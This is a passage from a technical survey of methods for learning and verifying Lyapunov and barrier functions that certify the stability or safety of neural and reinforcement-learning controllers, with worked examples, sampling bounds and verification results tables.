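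Volume is also a misleading measure in high dimensions. A disc with an area of 3.14 × 10⁻⁴ has a radius of 0.01, but a 12-dimensional ball with the same volume has a radius of 0.5. The theorem's buffer is proportional to this radius, so in 12 dimensions, making the buffer ten times smaller requires a volume 10¹² times smaller.

*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) notes that the number of evenly spaced samples "tends to be huge" and develops conditions for samples placed at arbitrary points. It divides the space into regions whose corners are sampled states and shows that V decreases in each region. Samples can then be dense where the condition is nearly violated and sparse elsewhere.

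### What random samples can establish

Liu and colleagues themselves suggest random sampling as a way to bound the size of the violation set. Suppose a fraction p of the band violates the condition. The chance that N independent, uniformly drawn states all miss the violations is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If all N samples are clean, one can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

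p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

The sampling bound needs no Lipschitz constant, and its formula does not include the number of variables. In the planar example, the band has an area of 1.60, so the limit of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ is a fraction of 0.00024 of the band. About 29,000 random samples with no violations would establish with 99.9% confidence that the area of the violations is below the limit.

However, a controller that satisfies the theorem's conditions would nearly always fail a test that requires all 29,000 samples to be clean. The bad disc covers 0.0002 of the band, so about six samples would land in it on average, and the chance that none do is below half a percent. The test could allow a few samples in the disc and use their number to bound the bad fraction, but the disc is so close to the limit that distinguishing its area from the limit takes more than a million samples.

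The difficulty returns in high dimensions because the fraction that the theorem allows becomes tiny. A million clean samples bound the bad fraction by about 7 × 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence. If a single bad ball filled that fraction of a ball-shaped domain's volume, its radius would be 0.3% of the domain's radius in two dimensions and 37% in 12. The volume limit also depends on the unknown constants, so even a precise estimate of the bad fraction can't be checked against it.

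The samples must also be independent of the critic and spread evenly over the band. A simulator can start the system in any state, but a physical robot mostly visits the states its policy leads to. The transitions used to train the critic are not independent samples, because training fitted V to them. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) gives a bound that can be used with training data. If a function meets its conditions with some margin along n sampled trajectories, the probability that a new trajectory violates them is at most of order k/n, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of parameters. The bound is informative only when n is much larger than k, and POLYC's loss does not include the margin it requires.

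One can also search for the worst violation instead of relying on random samples to find it. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) run many noisy uphill searches on L_f V, group them into blocks and keep the highest value from each block. They fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and estimate the distribution's upper end point, the highest value L_f V could reach. They accept the region if an upper confidence bound on that end point is negative. They applied this method to a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, and they put the usual limit for deterministic methods at about 20 variables.

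Zanotta and colleagues' searches follow the gradient of L_f V, which is computed from the system's equations, so the method does not suit a model-free agent as it stands. Its confidence level also holds only if the searches have explored the region well enough, and they acknowledge that a finite run cannot generally confirm this. The planar example would be a hard case because the gradient points towards the inner edge of the band everywhere outside the bad disc, so a search finds the disc only if it starts inside it or enters it by chance.

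## Later work on the trade between proof and scale

Chang and Gao's sampled check left the size of the violations unknown. Gao's group then studied a simpler property than stability, whether the system stays inside a safe region, and measured how much of the region's boundary they could certify.

### Almost-barrier functions

Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, studied neural controllers that steer a car along a path. They wanted to know whether the car stays within a safe region around the path. A barrier function B answers this if it is negative at unsafe states, zero or positive at safe ones, and rising wherever it is zero:

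L_f B(x) > 0 whenever B(x) = 0.

When the barrier condition holds, a car that reaches the boundary of the safe region turns back, so the region is forward invariant. The condition applies only on the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the state space. An almost-barrier function may violate it on a fraction ε of the boundary's area.

The procedure starts from a controller trained with SAC. States that the car visits count as safe, and an automatic rule labels states around them as unsafe. Qin and colleagues fit B to these labels with a loss much like the Lyapunov risk, estimating the Lie derivative from consecutive states. They then lay a grid around the boundary and test every cell that the boundary crosses. Since B is a known network, they can bound its slopes over a whole cell. The Lie derivative also depends on the car's rates of change, so they query the simulator at the cell's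 centre and at one nearby state per dimension, then extrapolate to get a range for these rates across the cell. A cell passes if the lowest value consistent with both ranges is positive. Cells with violations supply new training data, and the process repeats.

| Simulator | Variables in B | Grid cells | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car model | 3 | 742,500 | 50 | 99.05% |
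| Car model with tyre slip | 2 | 22,500 | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 2 | 22,500 | 587 | 91.14% |

This check covers whole cells, whereas Chang and Gao tested only the cells' centres. It is still not a proof, because the extrapolation assumes that the second derivatives of the dynamics are negligible. The method needs no equations but needs a simulator that can start near the boundary. TORCS allows only a small range of starting states, which made certification harder.

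In the two harder simulators, B depends only on the car's distance from the path and its heading error. The state of the car with tyre slip also includes forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Qin and colleagues fill these in from the nearest recorded state, so a certified cell covers one plausible speed, not every speed at which the car could arrive.

Qin and colleagues write that the relaxed condition "no longer implies safety in the standard sense". The almost Lyapunov theorem limits the harm a small violation can do, but they have no such result for a gap in a barrier. Cars may also reach some parts of the boundary far more often than others, so a certified share of 91% does not mean a 91% chance of staying safe. Some uncertified cells may be harmless, since loose bounds alone can make a cell fail.

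Qin and colleagues propose a runtime monitor to cover the gaps. It marks the states on an inner level set of B from which the car could reach an uncertified part of the boundary within 50 time steps, assuming the worst path curvature. A human driver would take over when the car enters one of those states. The monitor is only as reliable as its prediction of the car's motion. They illustrate it but don't report how often it misses a danger or raises a false alarm.

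### Lyapunov-like proxy models

The group's next method gave up certification and used the learned function only to train a controller. In *Learning Stabilization Control from Observations by Learning Lyapunov-like Proxy Models* (2023), Ganai, Hirayama and colleagues, including Chang and Gao, aimed to train an agent to imitate an expert from the expert's states alone, as in a video, without the actions or a reward.

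The first step fits V to the recorded states by minimizing

V(0)² + max(0, −V(s)) + β₁ (c + (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt)²,

where c > 0 is a fixed rate and β₁ a weight. The last term is zero only when V falls at exactly the rate c. If V is zero at the target and falls at that rate along the expert's path, its value at any state is c times the time the expert still needs. With c = 1, a state four seconds from the target should have a value of 4. The fixed rate also rules out the flat function that threatens POLYC.

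In the second step, PPO trains the agent on the reward

g(V(s)) + β₂ min(0, (V(s) − V(s′))/Δt).

The function g rises as V approaches zero (one choice is −log V), and the second term penalizes any increase in V, as POLYC does. The title includes the word "proxy" because nobody has checked the Lyapunov conditions away from the expert's trajectories. Those trajectories also show how the system behaves under the expert's control, and it may behave differently under the agent's.

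Ganai and colleagues compared their proxy method with Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation (GAIfO), which trains a network to tell the agent's transitions from the expert's and rewards the agent when the network classifies its transitions as the expert's. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, the proxy method scored at least 0.85 in every environment and with every number of expert trajectories tested. GAIfO did little better than random at keeping a one-legged robot standing and at swinging up a two-link pendulum, though it learned to drive a simulated car well.

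They also tested the controllers on a small real car, which the 2021 paper had not done. The controllers came straight from a simulator and drove the car along two paths at a target speed of 0.3 metres per second, issuing a new command every half second. The proxy method followed both paths fairly well, while the car under GAIfO gradually drifted away. Controllers trained with a quadratic function or with the 2019 Lyapunov risk also followed the paths less closely than the proxy method. The results are given as plotted trajectories without error figures, so they show that the method can transfer to hardware but not how reliably it does so.

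### Allowing the function to rise for a few steps

A different group at the same university tried to certify policies that reinforcement learning had already produced. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), Long, Cortés and Atanasov no longer require V to fall at every step. If x₁, …, x_M are the next M states after x, they require

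(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where the weights σᵢ are never negative and average at least 1. If V were at least V(x) at all M future states, the weighted average would be too. So V must drop below its present value at some point within M steps. The same argument then applies from that state, and V keeps reaching new lows.

Their worked example is the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), whose state doubles at every step without control. The cost of each step is x² + u², and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future costs count. The optimal controller stabilizes the system exactly when γ exceeds 1/3. Below that, it uses too little control to stop the state from growing.

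An earlier one-step test, which builds its Lyapunov candidate from the discounted cost plus a quadratic term, certifies stability only when the discount factor γ is above 0.809. A two-step test with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. At γ = 0.5, neither test certifies the controller, even though the state shrinks by 28% per step.

The gap in this example comes from the inequalities that the tests use to show a decrease without calculating the closed-loop motion directly. The example doesn't show that one-step Lyapunov functions are inadequate, because every candidate in it is a multiple of x², which decreases at each step whenever the system is stable.

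For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues start from the value function the reinforcement learning algorithm learned and add a neural correction. A second network chooses the weights. They applied this to policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, with M = 15, and to swing up a pole on a moving cart, with M = 20. They left PPO out of the cart-pole test because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states.

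The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole. If the states were drawn independently and uniformly, then with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.07% of the pendulum's test region and 0.0007% of the cart-pole's violate the condition. The cart-pole has four dimensions, so if its test region were a ball, the violating states could still fill a smaller ball with 5% of its radius. The tests also excluded a small ball around the target. The method needs only simulated trajectories, but its evidence about these policies is statistical, even though the paper's title uses the word "certifying".

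Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs for other controllers, which they trained together with V from known equations. These controllers were small, with eight units per layer, and the weights σᵢ were fixed. They were verified with α,β-CROWN, which computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the box and computes new bounds for each part.

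Moving from a one-step to a three-step condition enlarged the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6 for a pendulum, from 21.8 to 23.9 for a path-following vehicle, and from 103.3 to 113.5 for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. Verification took longer because the tool had to bound several future states. The certified region is also no longer forward invariant, since a trajectory may leave it for a few steps before returning, which matters if an obstacle lies just outside.

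These proofs cover models that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds. A proof for the continuous-time system would also have to cover the motion between steps. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying reinforcement learning policies with learned weights is still computationally challenging.

### Building stability into the reward or the controller

Engineers who already know a suitable Lyapunov function can write it into the reward. This technique is called CLF-RL, after control Lyapunov functions, whose value can be decreased by some control input at every state away from the target. It has produced stable walking in a humanoid robot. The optimal controller for such a reward provably makes the system exponentially stable, meaning that the system's distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. The proof covers continuous and discrete time and allows for the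 extra reward terms that engineers use in practice. However, it applies to the optimal controller, and training usually finds only an approximation, so each trained network still needs its own check.

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, also learn the Lyapunov function V. Their method requires the system's equations, and the control input must enter them linearly. Their controller is a linear controller plus a correction that acts only where the linear part doesn't make V fall fast enough. For training, they construct an artificial version of the system's motion by removing whatever component makes V fall too slowly. This version is stable by construction, and the loss is the squared difference between the artificial and real motions.

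Near the target, the correction shrinks faster than the linear part, which proves local stability without a solver. Stability from every starting state requires the difference to stay below the prescribed rate at every state outside a small ball. Pauli and Barreau checked whether V decreases on a grid over the training domain and found violations only near the target. They acknowledge that they did not formally verify the condition, and a grid over a bounded square could not establish it for the whole state space.

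In simulations of two systems with two state variables each, their controllers converged from all 24 starting states with all five random seeds. One version for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, settled in about 6 seconds but used control inputs as large as 8,614. Requiring a slower decrease far from the target cut the peak input to 28.7 but doubled the settling time. The method does not yet handle limits on the input, which real motors always have.

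### Full verification with known equations

A faster verifier has since made the 2019 approach far more practical. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and then verify them in continuous time. They use a theorem of Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction with a function W. One such function is

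W(x) = tanh( a ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt ),

where the integral follows the motion from x onwards, and a and p are positive constants. It adds up the system's distance from the target over all future time. W is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, because a system that never settles accumulates an infinite total.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues use the network's current values to estimate where the edge of the region of attraction lies. They draw some training states from inside the estimated region and some from outside, and they enlarge the training domain to contain the trajectories that converge. Random sampling works poorly because the region can be tiny compared with the domain. For a cart-pole, it filled less than 1% of the domain, and no run with random sampling passed even a test on simulated trajectories. In the second stage, they use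 a gradient search to look for states where V fails to fall, then train the network to correct those failures.

The verifier is α,β-CROWN, extended to bound the slopes of V. It checks that V falls throughout a band between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂, and that trajectories can't escape through the edge of the domain. These conditions prove that every trajectory starting below c₂ eventually drops below c₁ and stays there. The unverified core below c₁ took up less than 0.1% of the certified region in the paper's examples.

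The table gives the average size of the region over five runs, the best average among three earlier methods, and example times for dReal and α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Certified region | Best earlier region | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | 130.3 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,946.5 | 487.5 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
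| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169.2 | 306.3 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 122.0 | 24.1 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 73.8 | 14.9 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306.1 | 0.93 | no answer | 76,443 s |

For systems with two variables, the new verifier is between 30 and 10,000 times faster than dReal, but the cart-pole, with four variables, took 21 hours. The earlier methods work with discrete-time models, so region sizes can't be compared as directly as times.

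Li and colleagues could not complete the full proof for three six-variable systems. A strong gradient search found no violations, which is evidence but not a guarantee that none exist. For one of these systems, the planar quadrotor, they verified a very thin band around the level V = 0.2, which took 58 hours. This proves that the quadrotor never leaves the region inside that level, but not that it converges.

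Li and colleagues could not prove stability for a full quadrotor with 12 variables. More than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged, but longer gradient searches often still found states where V did not decrease. The almost Lyapunov theorem was designed for this kind of case, but Li and colleagues did not measure the violations, so it can't yet be used to prove stability.

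They also found an error in the published code for the 2019 method. A vehicle on a circular path must keep its wheels turned even when it is exactly on course, but the code forces the steering to zero there. The vehicle therefore cannot stay at the target state, and the claim that it converges there does not hold. The solver could not have caught this because its formula excludes a ball around the target.

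Verification is also easier if the network satisfies some of the conditions automatically. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), whose output V always lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance to the target. V cannot be flat or negative, so they only need to check that it decreases. They divide the domain into cells and use CPLEX, a commercial optimization program, to bound the largest possible increase of V in each. CPLEX represents each unit of the networks by a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and α,β-CROWN supplies bounds on the system's motion. After certifying the training domain, they verify successive rings around it to enlarge the certified region without retraining.

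They tested two systems with two variables each, over five runs. For the pendulum, they certified an average region of 132 within the training domain with the PLNet, compared with 60 with a quadratic function. Long and colleagues had certified 89.6 with their three-step condition on the same pendulum and domain. Adding rings raised the PLNet's average to 821, and the process, including training, took about four minutes.

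On the path-tracking task, the PLNet's region grew to 24 with the added rings, but the quadratic function's region reached 56 in half the time. A neural Lyapunov function is therefore not always worth the extra time, even though a quadratic one had failed on POLYC's pendulum controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a neighbourhood of the target from their check, as Chang and colleagues did, and say it does not establish convergence to the exact point. Their method also requires the equations of motion, and they leave higher dimensions to future work.

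### Proofs from data

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, come closer to the model-free setting. They assume that the unknown dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions,

ẋ = A Z(x, u),

where an engineer supplies the list of functions Z and the data determine the weights A. The list may contain functions that turn out to be irrelevant, but it must include every function that matters. If the measurements of states, inputs and rates of change are exact and varied enough, linear algebra recovers A exactly. For measurements with bounded errors, Hu and colleagues derive stricter conditions that cover every set of weights consistent with the data.

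With the equations recovered, Hu and colleagues run a loop like the 2019 one and use dReal to verify the result outside a small ball. Inside the ball, they use a separate argument based on the linearized system to cover the region around the target that Chang and colleagues had left unverified. This argument needs a bound on how strongly the motion curves away from its linear approximation. They use the largest value found at densely sampled states, which may be below the true maximum, so the proof is incomplete without a rigorous bound.
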